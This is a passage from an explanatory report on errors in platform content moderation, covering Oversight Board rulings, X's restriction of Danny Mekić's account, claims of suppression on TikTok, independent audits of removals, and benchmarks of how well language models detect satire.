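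Meta still maintained that the post broke its rule and restored it only because it was newsworthy. The Board found that the slogan was political rhetoric, not a credible threat, so the post had broken no rule, and it overturned the original removal. This mattered because Meta's exception covered a single post, while thousands of others probably used the same words. Meta granted only 68 newsworthiness exceptions worldwide in the year to June 2022. It had allowed the slogan for everyone on three earlier occasions, during fuel-price protests in 2019 and around an election and water shortages in 2021. It became more reluctant to do so after criticism for allowing "death to" statements in an earlier crisis. When the death of Jina Mahsa Amini in police custody set off nationwide protests in September 2022, Meta did not allow the slogan again.

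Meta argued that it needs "bright-line" rules because moderators working quickly can't investigate how serious each threat is. The Board accepted much of this, agreeing that threatening statements against people at high risk should normally be removed, and it rejected a rule that would always allow "death to". "Marg bar Salman Rushdie" is different because of the fatwa against the novelist and the attempts on his life. Calls for politicians' deaths during the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 were also different, because the politicians were plainly in danger and the phrase was not ordinary political rhetoric in English. The Board instead asked for an exception for one slogan, in the context of protests in one country. Moderators can apply that exception almost as mechanically as the old rule, but Meta has to recognise the need for it before the protests are over.

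Meta adopted the exception in January 2023. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader*, the company also searched for past strikes to reverse and started automatically restoring some posts when a score indicated that the removal was very likely an error. It declined to publish its criteria for closing appeals. Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* reports that the Board later found about 30% more Instagram posts with the slogan and no statistically significant change on Facebook. Like the count of "shaheed" posts, this comparison can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of events.

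### A film poster and a fact-checker's video

In August 2024 a Facebook user put the faces of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for US president, and her running mate Tim Walz on the poster for the comedy *Dumb and Dumber*. As in the original, the two figures were pinching each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed the picture under its bullying and harassment rule, which forbids "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings". Neither the Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* nor Meta's *Depiction of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) states whether software or a person decided to remove it.

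Meta restored the Harris-Walz picture after the Board asked about the case, because it does not count pinching somebody's nipple through clothing as sexual activity, not because the picture was satire. The Board formally overturned the removal on 23 October, 13 days before the election, and put more weight on the satire. It called the picture a commonplace satirical image and distinguished it from two AI-generated pictures that put real women's faces on nude bodies, which it had earlier found to break the same rule. Years before, the Board had asked Meta for adequate procedures to assess satire. Meta reported that it had complied but has published nothing to demonstrate it. The Oversight Board (2026) cited both the Iranian slogan and the Harris-Walz picture in an October statement on Meta's handling of elections.

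Automated moderation can also wrongly remove educational posts. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes a video in which a staff member at the British fact-checking organisation gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok's automated systems flagged the video for "violent and criminal behaviour", and TikTok removed it and rejected Full Fact's appeal. TikTok lifted the resulting strike only after Full Fact completed a quiz on the platform's guidelines. Within five days of Full Fact's public complaint, TikTok reinstated the video and called the removal a moderation error.

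Full Fact suspects that the system reacted to keywords or themes without accounting for the video's purpose. That is plausible, but only TikTok could confirm it. Full Fact also quotes TikTok's claim to remove 99.3% of violating content, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmless posts TikTok removes.

### How well language models recognise satire

Newer language models might avoid some of these errors if they could tell when a writer is joking. Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, using about 2,000 sentences from Romanian satirical and ordinary news sites. Human annotators had labelled every sentence, and the models had to classify each as satirical or factual.

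| Model | Satire taken as fact | Ordinary news taken as satire |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 10.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.0% | 28.2% |

The first column matters most for wrong removals, because a system that takes a satirical statement literally may remove it as false or threatening. GPT-6 Luna, the newer model, did much better on that measure, but largely because it labelled almost every doubtful statement a joke. Overall it did slightly worse, with a macro-F1 (the average of its scores for the two categories) of 68.1%, against 71.3% for GPT-5 mini. Tossing a coin would score at most about 50%.

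A bigger model made little difference. On a harder set of 391 sentences that mixed Romanian with another language, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3% and GPT-6 Luna 58.1%. Training on labelled examples helped more, raising the score of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, from 70.2% to 78.3% on the original Romanian sentences.

These error rates come from models that saw one sentence at a time, with the names of people, places and organisations replaced by tags, not from any platform. A human reader would also struggle with a joke about a particular minister without the minister's name or the rest of the article.

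Models look far better when they have the whole article and know that it is satire. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) asked models to explain articles from two satirical sites, the Australian Betoota Advocate and the American Onion. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.08 and 4.48 out of 5 for identifying the real target of the joke in 100 Australian articles. Four small open models averaged between 1.68 and 2.03 on up to 500 Australian articles, and often repeated invented people and events as if they were real. Another AI model gave the scores without verified reference material, and people checked only 50 answers, all from one of the small models. The test also doesn't show whether the stronger models would have noticed the satire without a hint.

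Platforms have a financial incentive to use small models. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2025), in *WISE*, trained and tested lightweight models on 20,000 items, half of them satire and half fake news. The most accurate model got about one item in eight wrong (87.58% accuracy). That figure may overstate its ability to recognise satire. Smădu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models had learned to recognise the style of particular outlets instead of the satire itself.

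### Satire as a cover

A broad exemption for satire would protect some legitimate jokes, but people also use humour to abuse others and spread falsehoods. In *Image of gender-based violence* (2024), the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a post that mocked a target of such violence. *Deceptive Humor* (2025) presents a dataset of humorous comments built around fabricated claims.

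Researchers differ widely on when satire counts as misinformation or harmful content. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) uses an AI fact-checker whose instructions list satire that readers might take as fact among the signs of misinformation. That is a reasonable way to measure whether people are misled, but as a removal rule it would punish satirists for other people's misreadings. *Read as You See* (2025) goes much further in its instructions for classifying memes about the pandemic, which treat "critical satires, mockeries or exaggerated caricature" of politicians as harmful. A platform that adopted this standard would remove many ordinary political cartoons.

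None of the three posts that the Board restored needed a general exemption for satire. The police cartoon and the film poster already complied with Meta's rules, and the Iranian slogan needed an exception that would cover people who used it in earnest. A broad exemption would also require somebody, or some software, to decide what counts as satire. GPT-6 Luna took nearly half of the ordinary news sentences for jokes, so a platform that relied on it could exempt many serious claims. (The test contained no deliberate fabrications, so it can't show how many of those would get through.)

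Invented quotations are the hardest case, because both satirists and people who want to damage a candidate often make them up. *FakeSpotter* (2026) notes that satire and misinformation share surface features, and that software which examines only the wording cannot determine the writer's intent. Requiring satirists to label their work would help readers of the original post, but anyone can add a label to a malicious fabrication or crop one out of a screenshot.

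## Political posts shown to fewer people

When a platform demotes a post instead of removing it, the post stays up and its author may never learn that fewer people are seeing it. In one of the few well-documented cases, X, formerly Twitter, made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher and privacy activist, hard to find for several days in October 2023. He took the company to court.

### Mekić against X

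The European Commission had proposed a law against child sexual abuse that Mekić thought would enable mass surveillance. On 11 October he posted that it would mean scanning the chats of hundreds of millions of people to find relatively few criminals. He linked to an article by the Dutch broadcaster NOS whose headline contained the word "kinderporno" (child pornography). X's software, which searched for posts containing particular words, flagged his as a possible violation of the policy on child abuse material and restricted his whole account.

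X stopped suggesting his name when other users began to type it, removed his posts from search results, and kept them out of the timelines of people who did not follow him. It did not notify him. He found out on 13 October, when other users told him they couldn't find him, and he complained to X that day and again on the 15th. On the 16th, X lifted the restriction after a further review found that the post broke no rule, again without telling him.

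According to Universiteit Leiden (2025), Mekić heard from those users shortly after posting about his own newspaper article on the proposed law. The trigger was the post from two days earlier, but X identified it only in January 2024, and before then he had reason to suspect the article. X also told him that it had safeguards to spare journalists and researchers, and in court it described him as both a journalist and a researcher.

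Mekić brought two cases, which the Amsterdam District Court decided on consecutive days in July 2024. In the first (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024), the court applied the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people extra rights when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. X argued that the decision was not automated because people had set the system's parameters. The judge disagreed because no person had taken part in restricting this account. The restriction also affected Mekić significantly, since he used the account professionally and a suspected link to child abuse could have had serious consequences for him.

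The judge found that X should have told Mekić about the restriction when it imposed it and explained what might follow, but did not fault X for restricting the account while it checked the post. The judge ordered X to explain the automated decision and hand over Mekić's records, including those in Guano, an internal log of every action taken on an account. X would owe €4,000 for each day of delay.

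The second ruling (Court of Amsterdam, 2024, in English translation) was more critical of the restriction itself. Mekić paid for his account, and the judge held that X had broken its contract with him. Fighting child abuse material would have justified X's intervention, but this post contained none. The judge awarded him $1.87, the part of his subscription fee that covered the restricted days.

Mekić also relied on Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to give clear and specific reasons when they restrict a post's visibility. X replied that it had restricted an account, not a post, but the judge answered that hiding the account also hid the posts. X also pointed to the huge number of messages it handles, but the judge noted that the law puts additional duties on large platforms. The judge found that X had violated Article 17 but refused to declare this formally,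 because Mekić by then knew the reasons and had not claimed any harm from the violation.

Leerssen (2024) writes in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that, to his knowledge, this is the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the Act. But the $1.87 compensated Mekić for the broken contract, not for the missing explanation. A user with a free account would have had no fee to recover.

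X handed over some information in August 2024, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but blacked out large parts of the Guano notes as trade secrets. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that Mekić had received only about 10% of his data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted notes and rejected most of X's objections on 14 April 2026. After two and a half years, Mekić had won access to most of the record of his five-day restriction. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes two exceptions, for employees' names and for the exact times of automated actions, which could show bot operators how fast X's systems react.

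### Detecting demotion from outside

Few users will go to court, and without the platform's records it is hard to tell demotion from a chance drop in views. A recommender system ranks posts for each reader using scores that nobody outside the company sees. Reach also varies widely without demotion. On TikTok, most views come from the For You feed, which shows videos to people who do not follow the creator, so even an account with a steady following can have very uneven view counts.

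*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative US survey of how people concluded that a platform had shadow banned them. They did so most often because their engagement dropped (44%), followed by checking from a second account (42%).

A drop in an account's reach compared with its own past is weak evidence that the platform demoted it. Suppose a campaign volunteer's posts usually reach 1,000 people and this week they reach 200. The platform may have demoted the account, but the news may have shifted to other topics, last week's posts may have been unusually popular, or the platform may have changed its ranking for everyone. A better comparison would include similar accounts that posted about other subjects in the same week. Claims of reduced reach in Brazil's 2026 campaign have the same problem.

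Search-visibility tests are more direct. The tester checks from outside whether an account appears in search suggestions and results. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020), Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan adapted such tests from the website shadowban.eu and ran them on some 2.5 million Twitter profiles. They warned that their counts might be too low, because Twitter might have other ways of reducing visibility that nobody could test for. They did not think the counts could be too high. That is probably right for a large crawl, but a single user who fails to find an account may have blocked it or switched on a filter for sensitive posts.

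A search test on 13 October 2023 would have detected two of the three restrictions on Mekić, but not the one that kept his posts out of strangers' timelines. That restriction may matter most to a campaign trying to reach undecided voters.

Studying timelines requires a different method, in which researchers compare pairs of accounts that are alike except for one feature. Two accounts can post similar videos, one political and one not, or two automated accounts can watch different material while researchers record what the platform recommends next. A single pair is weak evidence because even identical videos can reach very different audiences by chance. The platform may also detect the experiment. During the audit described in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), TikTok banned five of the researchers' automated accounts. It banned 15 more afterwards, and it banned accounts in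 Italy so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit there. They suspected that the cause was their proxy servers, some of which were not in the countries they were supposed to be in. If TikTok had quietly demoted the accounts instead, the researchers could have thought it was responding to political content when it was responding to bots.

### Meta's default against political recommendations

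Platforms sometimes deliberately reduce the reach of political posts without targeting anyone in particular. In February 2024 Instagram and Threads stopped recommending political posts from accounts that a user did not follow. The change affected the Explore page, Reels, recommendations in the feed, and suggested users, according to Scripps News' *Instagram, Threads to no longer recommend political posts*. Users could opt out, but Instagram had introduced the setting quietly, and tutorials on switching it off spread only in March. The Markup's *Instagram Creators* (2024) explained how creators could check whether Instagram counted their posts as political.

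Facebook had earlier announced tests that would reduce political content for a small share of users in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the US (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021, *Political Content in Feeds*). It was responding to complaints that politics was taking over people's feeds, although political content made up only about 3% of what US users saw. The tests exempted official government agencies, so a citizen's criticism of a ministry could lose reach while the ministry's own posts kept theirs. In July 2022 Meta adopted one of the tested changes worldwide, giving less weight to comments and shares when ranking political posts.

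In January 2025, Meta moved away from its policy of showing political posts to fewer people. *Our Approach to Political Content*, which Meta updated that September, commits the company to treating political posts more like any other content and allows it to recommend them from accounts that people do not follow. Users who want to see fewer political posts now have to change a setting.

The 2024 default affected users much as X's third restriction affected Mekić, since both kept posts from people who did not already follow the account. But X's software had mistaken a news link for possible child abuse material, and X agreed that this was wrong. If Instagram's classifier labelled a call to vote as political and Instagram then did not recommend it, the classifier was right and the system worked as Meta intended.

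The default was meant to show political posts to fewer people, so applying it to a political post was not a false positive. A false positive would have been a photograph of a birthday cake that the software classified as political. A more accurate classifier would have made fewer such mistakes, but it would also have limited more calls to vote. Objections to the default, like those to Meta's old ban on "shaheed", concern the policy itself, and an error rate can't settle whether they are right. Appeals would not have helped much either, because there was no mistake to correct. Readers could change the setting, but someone who posted about politics could not change it for them.

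Someone whose political posts on Instagram lost half their audience in the spring of 2024 could have wrongly concluded that Meta had singled them out, when the loss came from the default.

### TikTok after its change of ownership

On 22 January 2026, a joint venture took over TikTok's US business. Its investors include Oracle, a cloud-computing company led by Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump. Two days later, Alex Pretti, an immigration protester, was shot dead during the government's immigration operation in Minneapolis.

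According to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Taking Claims of Anti-Trump Censorship on TikTok Seriously*, users then reported on the 25th that videos mentioning "ICE" (the immigration enforcement agency), "Epstein", "Israel" or "Trump" had no views hours after posting, even on accounts with large followings. Some also found that private messages containing "Epstein" did not arrive.

TikTok blamed a power cut at a partner's data centre. According to Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026), the company said creators were temporarily seeing zero views on videos that people had watched. If so, these users were comparing their past reach with a faulty view count. Reason (2026) found the same zero counts among people who had posted about HIV or being ill, and suggested that politics seemed to be the target because so many people were posting about Pretti that weekend.

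The best test of the explanation came from Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, in which eight academics compared political and non-political videos over the same days. They tracked public posts containing words such as "ice", "alex pretti", "trump" and "epstein", alongside "recipe" and "oscar". Posts on every subject fell almost to zero on 25 January, the day of the outage, including recipe posts, which a filter against criticism of Trump would not have stopped. Mentions of ICE and the Minneapolis shootings recovered about 24 hours later. Total views also fell and then began to rebound.

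The data fit an outage much better than a broad political filter, but they do not rule out a narrow one. TikTok could have demoted a small number of posts without visibly changing the totals. It could also have demoted criticism of ICE and promoted praise of it undetected, because both contain the same keyword. The academics had no access to private messages, so the claim about "Epstein" remains untested. TikTok says it did not change its algorithm after the sale. Guinaudeau, one of the eight academics, told NPR that outsiders cannot verify such statements, according to *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026), an NPR story reprinted by Michigan Public.

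Ibrahim and Girmay looked for a more lasting effect. They first sorted 67 accounts into opposing sides on Trump, Israel and Palestine, and immigration enforcement. From 3 to 28 April 2026, they recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from those accounts, then compared views per follower. The result depended almost entirely on what they counted as one observation. The table gives the p-value for the Israel-Palestine comparison, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two sides had the same reach.

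| One observation is | p-value |
|---|---|
| an hourly view count | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |
| a video | 0.0004 |
| an account | 0.81 |

The first figure overstates the evidence that TikTok suppressed pro-Palestinian videos, because it counts hourly readings of the same video as separate evidence even though a video's view count changes little from one hour to the next. Ibrahim and Girmay demonstrated the problem by assigning the accounts to sides at random, which removed any real effect. The hourly method still produced a significant gap 95% of the time, compared with about 4% for the account method.

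The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one, and views do not rise in proportion to followers, so this measure makes large accounts look suppressed. The researchers also first recorded the typical pro-Israel video 128 hours after it was posted, but the typical pro-Palestinian video less than one hour after, when it had had little time to collect views.

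Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that there was no moderate-to-large suppression of either side, but their margin of error for the Trump comparison still allows for a pro-Trump account to have more views per follower than an anti-Trump account in about three-quarters of pairings, where half would mean no difference. Their study would not detect a five-day restriction on a single account, like the one on Mekić, or a policy like Meta's if it reduced views equally for both sides. The view counts are also worldwide totals, so foreign views would dilute the effect of any suppression confined to the US service.

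Officials have added little evidence. In January California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review and asked the state's Department of Justice to determine whether TikTok had broken the law. His office said it had "independently confirmed instances" of suppression but gave no details (The Star, *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism*, 2026). Neither the governor nor the department appears to have published findings since.

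## Independent tests of how often moderation errs

Outsiders can detect a removal more easily than a demotion, because the post disappears. Researchers without access to a platform's records can estimate its errors by collecting posts and later judging whether the ones that disappeared should have been removed, or by sending test posts through the filter and recording which ones get through.

The first method misses the fastest automated removals, in which software blocks a post at upload or deletes it before the researchers collect it. It also picks up posts that the platform didn't remove, because authors delete their own posts, close their accounts or make them private, and the volunteers who run a Facebook group can remove posts too. If a platform wrongly removes a post and restores it before the next check, the researchers miss the error.

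Researchers who use test posts know what they sent, so they can see when a post is blocked at upload and don't have to worry about authors changing their minds. But test posts are not a sample of what people write, and nobody should post thousands of hateful messages where strangers can read them. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) wanted a platform with adjustable moderation tools where only they would see the messages. Of the 43 largest platforms that host users' posts, only Reddit and Twitch were suitable.

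### The Voice referendum

In October 2023 Australians voted on whether to create the Voice, an Indigenous advisory body to parliament. *Is content over- or under-moderated in the Voice referendum debate?* (2023), by the research group Reset.Tech Australia, describes tests for wrongful moderation and missed violations during the campaign. To test for wrongful moderation, the researchers recorded the latest 200 posts with #VoteYes and the latest 200 with #VoteNo on each of two platforms, Facebook and X. They checked weekly for four weeks whether each post had vanished, gained a warning label or abruptly stopped spreading, then judged whether the affected posts had broken the platform's guidelines.

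| | Facebook | X |
|---|---|---|
| Posts followed | 400 | 400 |
| Posts that vanished | 24 (6%) | 12 (3%) |
| Possible wrong removals | 1 (0.25%) | 8 (2%) |

Reset.Tech Australia calls its estimates of 0.25% and 2% generous overestimates, because it blamed the platform when the cause was unclear. That description is fair for X, because five of the eight posts came from three accounts that X had suspended, possibly for other posts or for behaving like bots.

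The Facebook figure depends much more on guesswork. The researchers attributed 23 of the 24 disappearances to the users who posted them or to group moderators, often with good reason, since two prolific users seemed to delete their own posts habitually. But they also assumed that a group's moderators had removed four identical posts published within three minutes, which Facebook's spam filter could equally have removed. Six other posts vanished and came back a week or two later. The researchers thought the users had probably changed their privacy settings, but a successful appeal would look the same. Counting all 24 disappearances as Facebook removals gives a cautious upper limit of 6% for posts that stayed down, but even that leaves out anything Facebook removed before the researchers searched. The sample is also small, so one removal in 400 posts is compatible with a true rate from almost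 zero to about 1.4%.

To measure missed violations, the researchers collected more than 100 posts on Facebook, X and TikTok that falsely called the referendum unconstitutional or rigged. They monitored the posts for a week, reported them to the platforms, and monitored them for another week. Depending on the platform and the type of claim, 75% to 100% stayed up without a label or any visible demotion. Reset.Tech Australia's *Electoral process misinformation* describes an earlier test with 99 similar posts, in which the platforms also took down very few.

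Two details weaken this result. About three weeks before the vote, X withdrew the option to report electoral misinformation, so the researchers had to report those posts as hate speech, abuse or incitement. Facebook promised in its published rules only to reduce the spread of most false claims of this kind, not to remove them. The researchers could see view counts only for Facebook videos, so they would have recorded a demoted written post as a missed violation.

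The 2% is a share of ordinary posts and the 75% is a share of violating posts, so comparing them doesn't show whether platforms mostly err by leaving things up. Suppose 1% of 100,000 referendum posts broke a rule, and a platform missed 90% of those and wrongly removed 1% of the rest. It would miss 900 violations and wrongly remove 990 posts.

### Deleted comments in France, Germany and Sweden

*Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank based at Vanderbilt University, tracked comments on 60 of the largest media and political Facebook pages and YouTube channels, 20 in each of three countries. For two weeks per country in the summer of 2023, the think tank's partners recorded the comments every eight to ten minutes and noted which ones later disappeared. Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 (3.4%) disappeared.

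Legal experts then checked comments that had disappeared against national speech laws. They examined 1,000 from each platform in France and Germany, and all of the roughly 800 per platform in Sweden. The lawful share ranged from 87.5% on French YouTube channels to 99.7% on German Facebook pages.

Platforms forbid much that the law allows, so none of these percentages is an error rate. The lawful comments included spam (29.5% of the deletions on Swedish Facebook pages), personal abuse, and hate speech that fell short of a crime. One comment that the coders classed as lawful hate speech called the people of India a bunch of insects. A platform that bans dehumanising language would be right, under its own rules, to delete it.

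The study also can't distinguish deletions by software from deletions by people. A commenter may have deleted a comment to fix a typo, or a politician's staff may have deleted a criticism. The Future of Free Speech points out that Meta itself found 88.8% to 94.8% of the content it acted on in mid-2023 before users reported it. But those figures cover only content Meta acted on, so they don't show how many of the missing comments Meta deleted.

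The more interesting group is what the coders called general expressions of opinion, meaning comments with no attack, no spam and nothing illegal. These made up between 56.2% and 83.2% of the deletions, depending on the country and platform. If the platforms had deleted every one of them, wrong removals would come to roughly 2% to 3% of all the comments collected. If authors and page owners had deleted them all, the figure would be zero. (Some may also have broken a platform rule, such as one on misinformation.)

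The Future of Free Speech suggests that removing too much legal content may be a bigger problem than leaving up illegal content, but its data cannot support that comparison because nobody checked whether any of the 1.2 million comments that stayed up were illegal. It also suggests that Germany's high share of lawful deletions could be due to NetzDG, a German law that threatened platforms with large fines for failing to remove illegal posts. YouTube comments did disappear most often in Germany (11.5%), but Facebook comments disappeared about twice as often in France (1.2%) as in Germany (0.6%), and France had no such law.

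### One day of Twitter

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), the largest outside test, drew 540,000 tweets from everything posted publicly on Twitter during 24 hours in September 2022, about 375 million tweets and retweets. The sample covered eight languages and four countries where English dominates on Twitter. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy at the time. Abuse counted as hateful only if it attacked a protected group, such as a religion or nationality. Each tweet received the majority label, and the lead researcher rechecked every tweet that anyone had marked as hateful.

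In the random samples for the eight languages, 706 of 240,000 tweets (0.29%) were hateful. Five months later, 144 of the 706 (20.4%) were gone. Twitter's data showed whether it had suspended an account, but not whether Twitter or the author had deleted an individual tweet. Suspensions accounted for 8.6 percentage points, so Twitter removed between 8.6% and 20.4% of the hateful tweets. Scam tweets (56%) and adult content (50%) disappeared far more often. Calls for violence against a group disappeared no more often than other hateful tweets.

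Elon Musk bought Twitter during those five months. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the previous management, because its moderation team stayed for about a month after the purchase and most enforcement probably happens soon after posting.

The researchers captured tweets about ten minutes after they were posted. To see whether Twitter had already deleted the worst ones by then, they searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases such as "kill all jews". Only five of the 90 matches were real calls for violence, and the researchers took the survival of those five as a sign that Twitter removed little in the first ten minutes. This evidence is weak, because a filter that quickly deleted most genuine threats would also leave mainly harmless matches behind. Even with phrases this extreme, a keyword filter applied to the remaining tweets would have been wrong 85 times out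 of 90.

The audit measures missed violations much better than wrong removals. Twitter suspended 8.2% of users whose sampled tweet was not hateful within five months, almost the same as the 8.4% among those who had posted hate. But the sample contained only one or a few tweets from each user, so the 8.2% may include many people suspended for other tweets. In a group of users with neutral sampled tweets, the researchers estimated that 23% of the suspended users' other tweets were scams, against 0.2% for users who kept their accounts. The suspended accounts were also typically less than four months old, with about 20 followers. Many probably belonged to spammers whose sampled tweet happened to be harmless.

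Among users whose sampled tweet was not hateful, Twitter suspended 27% of those who wrote in Arabic and 11% of those who wrote in English. This could mean that Arabic speakers suffered more wrong suspensions, as BSR found for removals on Meta's platforms, or that Arabic Twitter had more spam accounts, but the audit doesn't show which.

### What software and reviewers could do together

Tonneau and colleagues also tested whether software could have done better on the same tweets. They tried widely used open classifiers, Google's Perspective API (a commercial tool that scores text for abuse) and GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, which has since released stronger ones. None could find most of the hate without flagging large numbers of harmless tweets. GPT-5.1 caught a lot of hate, but only a small share of the tweets it flagged were hateful. Many errors involved profane or insulting tweets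 that did not attack a protected group, and others involved tweets that quoted hate to discuss it, like the campaign volunteer's "vermin" caption.

The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% with the highest scores. Out of 100,000 tweets, roughly 290 would be hateful, and about 145 of those would be among the top 3,200. If a platform automatically deleted all 3,200, about 95% of its removals would be wrong. If it sent them to human reviewers instead, the reviewers would find one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 if they read tweets at random.

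The researchers simulated such a system. Software ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and how many likes, replies and shares they had received in their first ten minutes. Reviewers worked down the list at 100 tweets an hour, with three people checking each tweet. The researchers mainly measured what share of engagement with hateful tweets would be prevented by removing them promptly.

At the staffing levels X reported in 2023, the system prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Moderation worked reasonably well in English, French and German, but there was almost no effective moderation in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing 80% of this engagement across all eight languages would cost about 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. For English alone it would cost 1.3%, far below the maximum fine of 10% of worldwide turnover under the UK's Online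 Safety Act. The costs are manageable because engagement is so uneven. Two-thirds of hateful tweets got no early engagement, and the top 11% got 80% of it.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that platforms leave so much hate online because of how they allocate resources, not because of technical limits. The simulation supports this for missed violations, but it assumes that reviewers remove every hateful tweet they see and doesn't count the harmless tweets they would remove by mistake. Reviewers would make some of these mistakes, since even the trained annotators agreed only moderately on what was hateful. Having three reviewers per tweet is meant to reduce such mistakes, but it triples the cost. With one reviewer, the same 80% would take about 7,200 moderators and 2.6% of revenue. Three reviewers can also share a misunderstanding, as the two who banked the Colombian police cartoon may have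 done.

### Test messages on Twitch

Twitch is a live-streaming service where viewers comment in a chat beside the video. Streamers can switch on AutoMod, which holds suspicious messages for a human moderator to review, and choose how strict it is. Shukla and colleagues set up channels that nobody else could see and used three automated accounts. One sent messages, another recorded what appeared in the chat, and the third recorded what AutoMod blocked and why.

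Between December 2024 and January 2025, researchers sent AutoMod more than 107,000 English comments, some hateful and some harmless, from four research datasets. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments. It caught only 6% to 7% in the two datasets of implied hate, where the writer insults a group without using a slur.

AutoMod also blocked an average of about 16% of the harmless comments, ranging from 2% in one dataset to 41% in another designed to fool classifiers. Ordinary chat resembles neither dataset, so 16% is not the rate a typical Twitch viewer would experience.

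A smaller experiment tested whether Twitch's AutoMod follows the platform's guidelines, which allow sensitive words when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way. The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases, none of them slurs, and had GPT-4o write inoffensive sentences around them, some educational and some supportive of the group concerned. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at the "Some Filtering" setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These rates apply only to sentences built around phrases likely to trigger the filter, but someone using those phrases to discuss prejudice would have had trouble getting a message through.

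Two further experiments suggest that AutoMod made these errors because it reacted mostly to particular words. The researchers took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur, and AutoMod blocked all 110. When they slightly changed the spelling or punctuation of phrases it normally caught, its success rate fell from 100% to as low as 4%. It therefore missed bigots who worded their messages carefully and blocked people who used the flagged words for good reasons. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because AutoMod needed to read context better. The researchers found that recent language models, given Twitch's guidelines, did better than AutoMod.

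The method had two problems. Twitch kept banning the test accounts, probably because it suspected fraud, so the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts. Some messages also disappeared before they reached AutoMod, apparently because an earlier Twitch filter had caught them. The researchers noticed this only because they knew what they had sent, and collecting the visible chat would not have revealed it.

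### Dialect and words about identity

A filter that reacts to particular words may treat some groups of speakers worse than others. In 2019 two research teams, led by Maarten Sap and Thomas Davidson, reported that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets flagged tweets in African American English as abusive more often than other tweets. This happened partly because the people who labeled the training data had marked ordinary expressions in the dialect as offensive.

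According to Shukla and colleagues, a 2025 study by Hartmann and others tested moderation tools that companies, including OpenAI, sell or offer to other websites. It found that most of the tools blocked too many reclaimed slurs (words that a group has adopted for itself) and too many replies that argued against hate. The tools also often relied on identity words such as "black" when deciding what to block.

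None of these tests repeated the 2019 comparison of dialects, so they don't show whether current systems have the same gap. The Twitter audit provides a rough check on English from different countries. Among users whose sampled tweet was not hateful, Twitter suspended 3.8% in the United States, 3.4% in Nigeria, 3.0% in India and 2.1% in Kenya. These rates show no sign of a penalty for writing English outside the US. However, the audit compared countries rather than dialects, and the researchers could identify a location from the profiles of only about a quarter of users.

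### Do the errors fall on one political side?

American conservatives have long complained that platforms remove their posts and suspend their accounts because of their opinions. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission asked the public for examples of "technology platform censorship", and officials in the Trump administration spoke of a "censorship cartel" that silenced Americans' political speech. Like Human Rights Watch's call for cases about Palestine, the commission's request can turn up real mistakes but can't show how common they are.

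Macpherson (2025), in *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?*, reviewed studies published since 2018 and found little evidence that platforms moderate conservatives more because of their views. She was not a neutral party, because she works for Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that was preparing its own reply to the Commission. Several of the studies she cites show that right-leaning pages got more likes, comments and shares on Facebook than left-leaning ones. These results make a general suppression of conservatives unlikely, but they don't measure wrongful removals, which can happen to popular pages too.

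The more relevant studies start from the fact that platforms act against conservatives more often. In one, published in *Nature*, apparent Trump supporters were more likely to lose their accounts than apparent Biden supporters. The Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans rated the sites, and their accounts looked more like bots. In a 2020 study of YouTube, comments under right-leaning videos were more likely to disappear, but the difference was not significant among videos with similar levels of extreme content, misinformation and dislikes.

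A platform can apply the same classifier to two groups and still remove more posts from one than from the other. In a hypothetical example, each group publishes 10,000 posts, and the classifier catches 90% of violating posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break a rule | 100 | 300 |
| Correct removals | 90 | 270 |
| Wrong removals | 99 | 97 |
| All removals | 189 | 367 |

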